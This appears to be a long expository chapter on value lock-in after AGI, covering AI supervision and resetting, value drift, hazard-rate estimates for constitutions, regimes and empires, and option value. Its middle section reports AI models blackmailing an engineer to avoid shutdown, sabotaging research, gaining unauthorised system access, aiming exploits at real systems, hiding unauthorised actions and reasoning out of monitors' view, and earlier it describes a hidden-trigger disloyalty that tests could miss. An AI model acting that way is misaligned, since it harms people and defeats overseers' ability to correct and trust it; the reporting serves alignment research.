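AI systems that are regularly reset cannot do all of an institution's work, because some jobs, such as engineering a power station, require remembering earlier work. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting AI systems to a tested state whenever a job does not require long experience. Systems that do need to learn would work under supervisors that have learned less. For example, a research AI might spend months on a new design, but a copy that had spent far less time on the subject would have to approve it.

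The supervisors could also put the systems they oversee through simulated emergencies and opportunities to betray the institution. These tests would not reveal every danger. For example, an AI system might behave well until it saw the factors of a particular enormous number, which the testers could easily check but could not find, and so could not include in a test. They could respond by closely supervising any system that received such an unusual input, or by examining its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. If an argument changed the system's goals, good enough tools would let them notice the change without reading the argument.

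The institution would also have to decide who interprets the constitution. If every AI system had its own understanding of it, small differences might accumulate and lead to conflict. Finnveden and colleagues think a complex goal would probably favour a central group of interpreters, and all the other systems would try to do what that group wants. A system that was unsure what to do could then ask the interpreters. Because a single group would be a single point of failure, Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several groups that settle their differences before anyone acts on a ruling.

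Some questions may still cause trouble however the institution presents them. The institution could then choose an imperfect option that is clearly not catastrophic, and train simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it from everyone else. A more fearful institution might ban philosophy, or stop all technological and social change so that its judges never faced a new kind of case. This could keep even incoherent values stable, but an institution that stopped developing technology too early might be unable to leave the Earth before it became uninhabitable.

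These methods can block good changes as well as bad ones. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the methods would work against moral reflection, which many founders would hopefully want to influence their institution. They also warn that repeatedly resetting and testing AI systems could do great harm if the systems are conscious.

### Preserving data and preserving aims

The eleven-copy calculation shows that a file can very probably survive for a million years if its copies fail independently and no disaster destroys them all. But even if the data survives and every computer works perfectly, an institution can still undergo value drift, an unintended change in what an agent or institution aims at.

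Learning is one thing that could change the values of an AI system built to resist change. A system that runs an economy has to form new habits and rules of thumb. This may not affect its goals if they are stored separately from the rest of its thinking. But human values seem to be mixed up with many intuitions and ways of thinking, and Finnveden and colleagues say that if an AI system's values are too, it is hard to be confident that learning would never change them.

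Concepts can also shift. In the example of copied minds, "person" used to refer to one body with one set of memories, but it no longer does. A judge might count copies as people, count only the original, or give each family of copies one vote between them, and could honestly claim to be following the constitution in each case. There may be no fact about which answer the founders intended, so even a perfectly preserved mind might be making a new decision rather than following theirs.

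Majority voting helps only with errors that the voters do not share. If each of eleven judges has an independent 1% chance of misjudging a case, the majority will almost never be wrong. But if one case in 2,000 involves an argument that misleads all of them, the group has about a 39% chance of making at least one such mistake in 1,000 cases. Adding more copies of the same judge would not reduce that chance. Using judges with different backgrounds might, but they would also be more likely to disagree about ordinary cases.

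Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about preventing drift than about preserving information. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to. They also accept that institutions that keep investigating philosophy might all end up with similar values. If so, only institutions that refused to investigate could keep very different values stable.

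### Immortal rulers, designed successors and edited minds

MacAskill describes immortality as another way people could extend their control over the future. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, or train an AI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also stop biological ageing, in which case the people in power when AGI arrives could still be there millions of years later.

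The historical evidence on how much ageing matters is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that leadership succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, because most dictators may lose power for other reasons while the few long-lived regimes still change when their leaders die.

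People who do not want to live forever could design successors who share their values. At present, values change partly because children do not fully adopt their parents' views. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on a value, the value would have only a 1.8% chance of lasting 400 generations, or about 10,000 years. Exact copying would remove this source of change. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences people choose, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too.

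Moral views could become locked in without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, ordinary parents and companies could unintentionally end it by giving each new generation the moral views of their own time.

The third route is self-modification, which the zealot in MacAskill's example uses to make a faith unshakeable. Digital people could edit the code or neural-network weights that store their beliefs and preferences, and biological people might later alter their brains to similar effect. Early edits could have lasting effects even if nobody chose to make a belief permanent. For example, someone who made themselves a little more loyal to a movement would consider the next edit as a more loyal person, and might choose to go further.

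### Hanson's objection

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson disputes that immortality would make values stable. He notes that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, but their values often change greatly. People also change their values within a lifetime. Software never dies of old age, yet programmers keep changing what it does, and it tends to stop working properly over time, which programmers call rot. Hanson also sees good reasons to doubt that an AGI would have a separate module that kept its values safe from everything else it learned.

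Hanson is right that immortality is not enough to prevent change. His examples are weaker evidence against the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, because none of the organisations he cites could start up unchanged copies of its founders and ask them for a ruling. A firm replaces its staff every few decades, and the new staff choose their own successors. Software usually rots because the systems around it change. The original file may be intact and may still run on a machine that imitates an old computer.

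But the comparison with software also suggests that stability may have a drawback, since a program that runs only in an emulation of its original computing environment is of limited use to people with newer systems. Similarly, the more an institution relied on unchanged judges, the more it would have to explain the present to them. If it instead let its systems adapt freely, it would face the changes that Hanson describes. The proposal is meant to avoid both problems by letting some systems learn while others stay fixed. Its success depends on whether the fixed systems can understand the learning ones well enough to supervise them.

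Finnveden and colleagues' argument does not depend on Hanson being wrong about the separate module, since they designed fresh judges and resetting for cases where values and knowledge are mixed together. They also reply, in effect, to his point about organisations by arguing that many human regimes have been fairly stable even though their officials had goals of their own, so an institution whose staff began with the right goals would more easily remain stable.

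### Experiments on trained values

Researchers can test whether an AI system's trained values hold up in unfamiliar situations or after more training, though they cannot watch the system for a million years. Much of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2025 it reported that AI models from across the industry sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

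*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing this. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then tested it in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
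| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people about *their* ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The training on advice worked as well as the best training on dilemmas like those in the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. Models trained on such dilemmas improved on the test but not on separate audits of their behaviour, where the model trained on advice did best. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI's values to hold in new situations, since no founder could train it on every dilemma of the next 10,000 years.

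The result depended heavily on the quality of the examples. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this final rewrite, the rate of harmful actions rose from about 1% to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Despite this large improvement, a judge that failed in 19% of serious cases would be useless to a stable institution.

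Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the improvements survived further training. They trained three of four versions of a smaller Claude model on documents about the constitution, then trained all four with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The advantages of the earlier training persisted. But the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so they favoured the same values as the earlier training. The experiment does not show whether the improvements would survive thousands of rewards for other behaviour. The researchers warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that encourage cheating.

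Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI character in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Some models also gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" The models' trained values seem to have been partly attached to a character. An institution that stored values in a mind and later started it up as a judge would have to make sure that the judge still took itself to be the same character.

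*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* gives further evidence that trained improvements can carry over to new situations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. This suggests that AI systems may become good at correcting the values of other AI systems, as Finnveden and colleagues assume. But public benchmarks already measured all ten problems, whereas an institution would also have to find kinds of drift that nobody had described.

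Behaviour outside the laboratory has been less reassuring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had switched off some safeguards for the tests. It blames the incidents on poor operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

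Lindsey (2026) is similarly cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey's interpretability team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside AI models, has moved towards investigating misbehaviour as it occurs. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up unauthorised actions. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape the alignment of future models, which suggests that developers cannot yet predict this reliably.

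Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Supervisors who only read what a model writes may therefore miss more, and will have to examine its internal activity too. The supervision that Finnveden and colleagues propose relies on tools for doing this, which are still under development.

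These experiments mostly test whether training gave a model the intended values and whether those values guide it in new situations. None of them measures drift over long periods. Error correction would keep a stored copy of a model unchanged, including its faults. If the original judge would approve a disastrous policy in 1% of emergencies, so would every copy made from it a million years later.

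The number of tests also limits how confident we can be in a judge. If a judge passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.03% of the time in situations like those. An institution that decided 1,000 serious cases a year for a million years would decide a billion cases, and at a failure rate of 0.03% it would get 300,000 of them wrong. Having several judges vote on each case would prevent most of these errors if the errors were independent, but copies of one judge would often make the same mistake. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate was below one in a billion, we would need about three billion tests without a failure. An AGI-based institution might be able to run that many simulations, but they would still leave out any situation that its testers could not foresee or create.

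## Estimating how long the feature will last

Even an institution with reliable judges and many backups has some chance of ending each year. Its hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it will end, given that it has lasted so far. Someone who knew this rate at every age could calculate the institution's chance of surviving to any date. Over very long periods, that chance depends less on how high the rate is now than on whether it keeps falling.

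### Constant and falling risks

Suppose a regime has a 10% chance of ending in every decade, however long it has lasted. It survives *n* decades with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% after a century and about 0.003% after 1,000 years. Cutting the risk to 1% per decade raises its chance of lasting 1,000 years to 37%, but its chance of lasting 10,000 years is only about 0.004%. Lowering a constant hazard rate only delays the end, so almost everything that faces one eventually disappears. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the regime would need a yearly risk of about 0.7 in a million.

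The regime has a much better chance of lasting if it uses each period in power to secure a longer one. Its first term might last 10 years and each later term twice as long as the one before, with a 10% risk of losing power in each term. Twenty such terms take about 10.5 million years, and the regime has a 12% chance of getting through all of them. If the risk also halves each term, from 10% to 5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

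| Years since the start | 10% risk every decade | Terms double, 10% risk per term | Terms double, risk halves each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 310 | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| 10,230 | Practically none | 35% | 81% |
| 10.5 million | Practically none | 12% | 81% |
| 1.4 trillion | Practically none | 2% | 81% |

If the risks in successive terms are *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, the chance of surviving them all is

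(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

A regime's chance of lasting forever is the product of its chances of surviving each term. As long as no single term's risk is 100%, this product stays above zero exactly when the risks add up to a finite total. A regime that faces a 10% risk in every term will eventually fall, however long its terms become, because the total is infinite. If the risk starts at 10% and halves each term, the total never exceeds 20%, so the regime has at least an 80% chance of lasting forever.

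A regime can be certain to fall eventually even if its risk of falling shrinks towards zero. For example, if the risk in each term is 10% divided by the number of the term (10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on), the sum of the risks grows without limit, which makes the regime's eventual fall certain. But the sum grows so slowly that if each term is twice as long as the last, the regime still has a 65% chance of lasting 1.4 trillion years. Whether the sum is finite therefore matters for judging whether the regime could last forever, but a forecast up to a fixed date only requires adding up the risks before that date.

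### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's world government, which secures its power for 10 years, then 20, then 40, follows this pattern. His Forethought essay calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with a rocket fast enough never to fall back to Earth. He says only that the leaders are very likely to keep power in each period. A government with a 10% risk of losing power in every period fits that description, yet it will certainly fall one day. To escape in the strict sense of never falling, the government needs its total risk to shrink quickly from each period to the next, even though each period is twice as long.

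The Forethought study by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman gives some reasons to expect the risks to fall over time. A ruling group would not have to do all the work of securing stability at the start, and it could learn to build more stable AI systems over time. Much of the early effort might also be a fixed amount, spent on things like enforcing international agreements or reorganising a government so that it can continuously check its AI systems. After that, further stability might take little extra effort.

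Even rulers with no interest in the distant future might make these first investments, because AGI could speed up the social and technological changes that cause wars and shifts in power. If events happened a hundred times faster, a regime that now has a 1-in-300 chance of ending each year would have a 28% chance each year. Leaders who wanted to stay safe for just one human lifetime would then need institutions far more stable than any today.

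Some current leaders extend their time in office step by step. Freedom House's *Presidential Term-Limit Evasion Is a Global Problem* (2026) describes how Uganda's parliament repealed the two-term limit on presidents in 2005 and the age limit in 2017, which let Yoweri Museveni, then 73, keep running. In 2025, El Salvador and Chad both lengthened presidential terms and abolished term limits. But these changes removed only legal obstacles, and a president can still lose power in a coup and will eventually die.

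MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity, because AGI may arrive before those who now hold power lose it. He suggests that the American founders may turn out to have reached it, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and the world then adopts AGI-enforced institutions based on the founders' liberal ideas.

### How long constitutions have lasted

Historical records show how long comparable features lasted and whether they became less likely to end as they aged. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton report in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* that only half of constitutions last more than 19 years. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* gives a mean of 17 years across all countries since 1789. A few very old constitutions would normally pull the mean above the median, so the two figures were probably calculated differently, for example in how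 they count constitutions still in force.

Elkins and his co-authors also estimated how the hazard rate changes with age. I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) reports that it peaks at about 27 deaths per 1,000 constitutions a year at age 15, then falls to about 20 per 1,000 by age 50. The divorce rate of Norwegian couples has a similar shape, with a peak after six years. (The hazard estimate does not fit the 19-year median either, since at least 59% of constitutions would reach 19 if the yearly rate never exceeded 27 per 1,000.)

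This fall is too slow for escape velocity. In the example with doubling terms and a 10% risk per term, the yearly risk roughly halves each time the regime's age doubles, and even that is not quite fast enough for the regime to survive indefinitely. At that pace, the rate for constitutions would have fallen from 27 per 1,000 at age 15 to about 8 at age 50. At a constant rate of 20 per 1,000 a year, a constitution has a 13% chance of lasting another century and about a 1-in-600-million chance of lasting another thousand years.

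Some of the fall in risk may also occur because fragile constitutions tend to end first. If half of all constitutions had a constant 5% risk of ending each year and the other half a constant 1% risk, the average risk would start at 3%. After 50 years, most of the fragile ones would be gone and the average among the survivors would be about 1.5%, even though no constitution had become safer.

Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, two of the researchers behind these figures, have also studied Norway's constitution, which had lasted 200 years. The Local reports their finding that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions ever enacted had reached 100, though many of the others had been enacted less than a century earlier. They credit the Norwegian constitution's survival to how easy it is to change. The document may have lasted because many of its provisions were changed, so its age is poor evidence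 of how long a fixed rule would survive.

### How long rulers and regimes have lasted

The average lifespan of a regime depends heavily on what counts as the same regime. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018), in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, define a regime as the formal and informal rules essential for choosing leaders and keeping them in power. Their data cover more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries, colonies and other territories from 1789 to 2016. An earlier dataset by Geddes, Wright and Frantz treats Iran from 1925 to 1979 as one regime. Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953, because each changed how Iran was governed in practice. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, Djuve and colleagues count 925 regimes and the earlier dataset has 487, so the average regime in the newer data lasts about half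 as long.

How long regimes last also varies enormously by country. *Are We On the Cusp of a Global Wave of Regime Change?*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, contrasts the Sultanate of Oman, which has survived for centuries without major interruption, with Bolivia, which has had 43 regime changes since 1825 and whose regimes have lasted four and a half years on average. A global average would be badly wrong for either country.

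Anders Sandberg estimates that if ageing ended, the average dictator would rule for four more years, an increase of roughly a third on the present average of about 12. He discussed the estimate on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. It uses a statistical model of how age affects a leader's risk of losing power. New dictators have a high risk because they have many enemies. The risk falls as they remove rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Sandberg says that relatively few dictators die of natural causes and that most lose power to people in their own circle.

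Bryan Caplan expects ageing to matter far more. 80,000 Hours reports his view that, had Stalin been immune to ageing, there would be an 80% chance that he was still ruling Russia. This exchange took place in 2018, 65 years after Stalin died. A ruler with a constant risk of losing power and an average reign of 16 years would have only a 2% chance of lasting another 65 years. Caplan's figure implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 290. Stalin had already survived three decades in power and killed many possible rivals, so his risk was surely lower than average, but that does not show it was as low as 1 in 290.

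Sandberg's average is also a poor guide to extreme cases. If two dictators in every hundred would rule for a thousand years without ageing, they would matter more for the long-run future than the other 98 combined. No data can identify them, because no dictator has yet lived beyond a normal human lifespan.

An autocratic system often outlasts the dictator who runs it. *When Dictators Die* (2016) notes that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were at least 69 years old, but expects the systems they built to survive them. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup finds that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Ageing sets a firm limit on how long the feature can last if it is one man's rule, but may be only one of many dangers if it is a party's rule.

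### How long states have lasted

States usually last much longer than their rulers. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) analysed 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. The data fit a constant hazard rate well, meaning that an old empire was about as likely to end in a given year as a young one. Samuel Arbesman had earlier found the same pattern in 41 ancient empires, with a shorter mean lifespan of about 220 years. *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, by Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE also ended at a constant rate, but a much higher one, with half ending within ten years.

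At Ciliberti's rate, an empire has a 3.5% chance of lasting 1,000 years, so about six of the 168 empires should have lasted that long, and five did. At the same rate, an empire's chance of lasting 10,000 years is about three in a million billion.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues reached a different result for young states. In their study of 324 premodern states, the risk of ending rose steeply for the first two centuries and then levelled off, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. They suggest that environmental damage and growing inequality may weaken states over time. *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), their paper, adds that the levelling off allowed some states to persist for millennia. Neither study found the falling risk that escape velocity requires.

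These results depend on uncertain dates. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, compiled the start and end dates of more than 440 states. He warns that an end date may mark a complete collapse or just a change of ruling dynasty. Ciliberti counts the Roman Empire and the Byzantine Empire each as a single long-lived state, but divides imperial China into its separate dynasties. Kemp left out cases where the dates or the statehood were unclear, including Elam and Venice, two of Ciliberti's five longest-lived empires.

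Ciliberti's explanation for the constant rate is that an empire competes for resources with neighbours who keep adapting as it does, so it never gets permanently ahead. If this is right, the constant rate is much weaker evidence about a world government with no rivals than about a world of rival states.

### What could remove the past causes of change

Finnveden and colleagues go through the causes that have brought down governments and look for developments that could remove each one. They don't claim the list is complete. Karnofsky adds others in his essay on lock-in, including natural events and the limited ability of past governments to monitor their own territory.

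| Cause | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spanish invaders and their local allies ended the Aztec empire after about a century | World government, or lasting defence-dominance |
| Ageing and death | A new leader has different views from the old one | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI officials that can be copied |
| New technology | A new weapon or way of communicating helps a rival group | Technological maturity, or one coalition's overwhelming lead |
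| Coups by insiders | The army refuses to defend the government | Automated enforcement by loyal AI systems |
| Revolts by outsiders | Rebels defeat an army that stays loyal | Automated enforcement and a very large advantage in power |
| Natural events | Drought or a volcanic winter ruins harvests | Better forecasting, stored energy and settlements in space |

Foreigners can destabilise a state without invading it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost entirely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would remove both kinds of influence.

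New inventions would no longer upset the balance of power after technological maturity, but Finnveden and colleagues think they could stop doing so much earlier. If one coalition controlled most of the world's economy and as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, a new invention would be unlikely to help a powerless group enough to overtake the coalition. MacAskill adds that invention should slow as fewer discoveries remain. Better forecasts from AI should also stop rulers from losing power through simple mistakes.

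Natural disasters seem a smaller threat. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate of about a 1-in-10,000 chance per century that a natural disaster will wipe out humanity or permanently end civilisation. At that rate, civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. They expect an AI civilisation to do much better, because the worst asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions kill mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years. AI systems with nuclear power or enough stored energy would not depend on harvests. Complex life on Earth will probably end in one to two billion years as the Sun changes, so surviving longer would require settling in space.

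### One dominant power

Several of these remedies are much easier to apply if one institution controls the world. Finnveden and colleagues argue in their Forethought study that strikes would not harm such an institution if loyal AI systems did all its work, and that opponents could threaten it only through actions it could watch for.

The most extreme precaution would be to assign an AI system to watch each person. By the study's rough estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost $10 an hour in 2022. Watching eight billion people all day would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. One more decade at those rates would reduce the annual cost to between $2 trillion and $120 trillion, and AGI could also make the world far richer.

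Much less surveillance might be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it or from leaving for uninhabited parts of space, where they could found a rival civilisation. It might also want to control which ideas spread, but it would have little need to if its AI systems were truly loyal.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that the institution could prevent revolts and still let citizens change the system by voting. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity. Removing foreign rivals could reduce one source of risk, but centralised power might allow a single hack to cause worldwide damage that separate countries would have contained.

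MacAskill thinks concentrated power is fairly likely after AGI. If AI systems improved themselves faster and faster, a country or alliance with a small lead could soon have a decisive advantage, and would probably take steps to protect it. Whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves and how easily others can copy it. If progress is gradual, a country that stays six months ahead of its rivals may never gain a decisive advantage.

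### Defence-dominance and the first allocation of star systems

The world could also become stable without a single dominant power through defence-dominance, which means that territory is much easier to defend than to conquer. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. If defenders still had a large advantage at technological maturity, no later invention would take it away, and each group could keep whatever it held at that point.

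MacAskill thinks settling other star systems might produce this situation. If each system is easy to defend, the first allocation could shape the distribution of power indefinitely. Groups could still trade or give away systems later, but the results would depend on what each group started with.

The rule for allocating star systems could matter as much as who takes part. A group with 60% of the world's launch capacity, 20% of its wealth and 5% of its people might get about 60% of the star systems if each belongs to whoever arrives first, 20% if they are auctioned, and 5% if every person gets an equal share. Officials might choose a rule to avoid disputes over the next few decades without realising that they were settling who would be powerful in a billion years.

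The decision could come sooner than people expect. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would provide enough energy to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival. Collecting that much energy would require an enormous industry in space, so his timetable assumes that AI causes explosive growth.

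Defence-dominance would stop conquest from replacing one group's values with another's, removing one way that a group trying to keep its values unchanged could fail. It would not make anyone's values permanent by itself, because a group that could never lose its territory might still change its mind about what to do with it.

### Hanson on competition and aliens

Robin Hanson doubts that anyone will reach such a secure position. On Overcoming Bias, he argues that immortality is far from enough to let an agent take over the world. His example is bacteria, which compete fiercely even though biologists until recently thought they were immortal. He thinks MacAskill's scenario needs one AI to improve so suddenly that it leaves everyone else behind, which he finds unlikely. Without such a sudden improvement, immortal agents with different values could keep competing indefinitely.

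Karnofsky accepts that competition between societies is the source of change least likely to disappear, since advanced governments could still attack each other. But he gives three ways in which it might:

- Whoever first automates scientific research, even by a few months, could soon be the equivalent of several centuries ahead and take control of the Earth.
- Foreseeing this danger, the major powers could divide up the galaxy and agree never to enter each other's territory, perhaps with some means of enforcement.
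- Settlements in space may turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

Hanson's doubt applies most directly to the first possibility. The second doesn't require anyone to win, but the powers would have to trust the agreement or be able to enforce it. The third depends on physics and engineering that nobody yet understands well. Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his thinking about lock-in, and his argument shows only that competition could end.

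Even if competition continued, some features might become predictable, as in Karnofsky's competitive future. Hanson thinks competition could eventually select for the fittest values, though he expects this to take much longer than convergence under a powerful central authority.

Hanson also argues that a power that dominated the Earth would have to face expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". Finnveden and colleagues largely agree, and consider aliens the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable civilisation. This is a strong objection to claims about a trillion years, but it hardly affects claims about a million. A single late danger also reduces the chance of lasting much less than a recurring one does. If the regime with an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely had an even chance of surviving one encounter with aliens, its overall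 chance of lasting would still be about 41%.

### Weak evidence and unknown causes

Every government in the historical datasets depended on people who aged, disagreed and could change sides. None had the means of control that Finnveden and colleagues describe. The record is therefore only weak evidence that such control would fail, and it isn't proof that the control would work. A convincing argument for stability needs reasons why the causes of past change would disappear and new ones would not replace them.

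Unknown causes of failure make it difficult to estimate how long a feature will last. Suppose an institution starts with a typical empire's risk of failing, about 1 in 300 per year, and removes every known cause of failure. If the known causes made up 99.9% of the risk, a risk of 1 in 300,000 per year would remain. The institution would probably last more than 200,000 years, far longer than any state so far, but its chance of lasting a million years would be about 4%.

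It would take a very long time for an institution's own record to rule out a small yearly risk of failure. After 1,000 years without a failure, an observer could be 95% confident only that a constant yearly risk was below about 0.3%. There may also be surprises in physics. Finnveden and colleagues note that the universe is only about 13 billion years old and that people have studied it scientifically for only a few centuries, so nobody can be very confident about the next trillion years.

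Long-range forecasts of whether a feature will last depend mainly on the chance that its yearly risk of ending is extremely low. If an assessor gives a 95% chance that a regime's yearly risk is 1%, and a 5% chance that it is one in ten million, the regime has about a 5% chance of surviving 10,000 years, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Its chance of surviving a million years is still 4.5%. An assessor who used only the average risk, 0.95% per year, would wrongly conclude that the regime had practically no chance of lasting that long.

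Historical averages can therefore make an assessor too confident that a regime will fall. But this argument works only if there is a good reason to give as much as a 5% chance to the possibility that the regime's risk of falling is low. An assessor who gave that possibility a one-in-a-million chance would put the regime's overall chance of lasting at about one in a million.

A society that isn't locked in also has some chance of becoming so in any given period. Karnofsky observes that a society opposed to lock-in can keep reconsidering, and that once a society favours lock-in, it may need only a few years to make it permanent. If the chance of permanent lock-in is 0.1% each decade, the chance that it happens within 10,000 years is 63%. Finnveden and colleagues consider this accumulating chance a solid reason to expect society to eventually stabilise some of its features. The argument relies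 on the assumptions that permanent states exist and that the chance of entering one doesn't keep falling.

### Published estimates

In 2023, Finnveden and colleagues said they were especially confident that a civilisation could be stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology if it had to. Leaving aliens aside, they thought it more likely than not that a trillion-year stable society is possible. They suggested that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

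These are judgements about what is feasible, not forecasts of what will happen. If there is a 20% chance that such a society is feasible, a 30% chance that a group with enough power would try to build one in that case, and a 50% chance that it would then succeed, the overall chance is 3%. Finnveden and colleagues mostly leave open whether such a group would try and whether it would succeed.

In 2025, MacAskill forecast that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. He relied partly on forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, which then put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's short summary of his argument, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three.

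To illustrate the figure of a third, if the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, the variance of its value is 50² = 2,500. A fall of a third would reduce this to about 1,667. The variance would fall by that much if events this century moved the chance of the good future from 50% to either 79% or 21%. It would also fall by that much, on average, if there were a one-third chance that this century settled which value the future will have and a two-thirds chance that it changed nothing.

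MacAskill's estimate is consistent with both cases, but the two cases would call for different responses. In the first, we can expect this century to shift the odds substantially but leave later generations something to decide. In the second, later generations will have either as much influence as people have today or none.

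## Deciding whether to make a choice hard to undo

The drafters of the world constitution may be able to settle who holds power for a million years without being sure they have chosen well. They could entrench the text at once, leave it easy to repeal, or postpone the decision. Economists have a general argument for postponing a decision that nobody can undo. Someone who waits can still make it later, with better information.

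### Option value

The option value of a choice is the expected gain from keeping it open until people know more. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to conservation in 1974. In their example, which Sunstein (2008) discusses in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, officials must choose between preserving a virgin redwood forest for recreation and opening it to clear-cut logging. If they preserve the forest, they can still allow logging later, but they cannot bring it back once it has been logged.

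Suppose the timber is worth $50 million, and the standing forest has equal chances of proving to be worth nothing or $90 million. The forest is worth $45 million on average, so officials who compare averages will log it. If they wait until they know its value, they will log it half the time and keep it half the time, for an average of $70 million. Waiting is better if the delay costs less than $20 million. The economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar conclusion in 1974, showing that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average choose the irreversible option too often.

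Fisher later gave three conditions for option value: the future costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty may shrink with time, and at least one alternative is irreversible. The second condition is easy to overlook, but if nobody will ever find out what the forest is worth, waiting only delays the income from the timber. Likewise, a society that bans debate about its values gains little by postponing a decision about them.

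A choice can also become hard to undo before it is formally final. Sunstein describes a ruling in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, thought officials were less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than one they had just begun. If a project starts without a proper environmental review, a late review may therefore change nothing, even though the law still allows officials to stop.

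### Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversible harm

According to Sunstein, environmentalists mean two things by irreversible harm. Option value explains only one of them, a loss of flexibility, which can justify paying an "irreversibility premium" to keep a choice open. For example, Judge Richard Posner argues that modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions now would buy the option to slow global warming more cheaply later.

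The second is the loss of something incommensurable, meaning different in kind from anything people could receive in exchange. Sunstein thinks that climate change best fits the first conception and the extinction of a species best fits the second. He accepts that a species is not infinitely valuable, since people will pay only so much to save one, but he thinks decision-makers should understand what they would be losing before they put a price on it.

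Neither conception always favours caution, because every option may involve irreversible losses. A country that burns less coal may build more nuclear power stations, which carry permanent risks. It also cannot recover the money it spends on new equipment, and some economists have used this to argue for slower cuts in emissions. Future generations will probably be richer and know more, which is a reason to leave some problems to them. But this reason is weak if waiting would deprive them of the means to solve the problem, and Sunstein rejects a policy of "wait and learn" for climate change.

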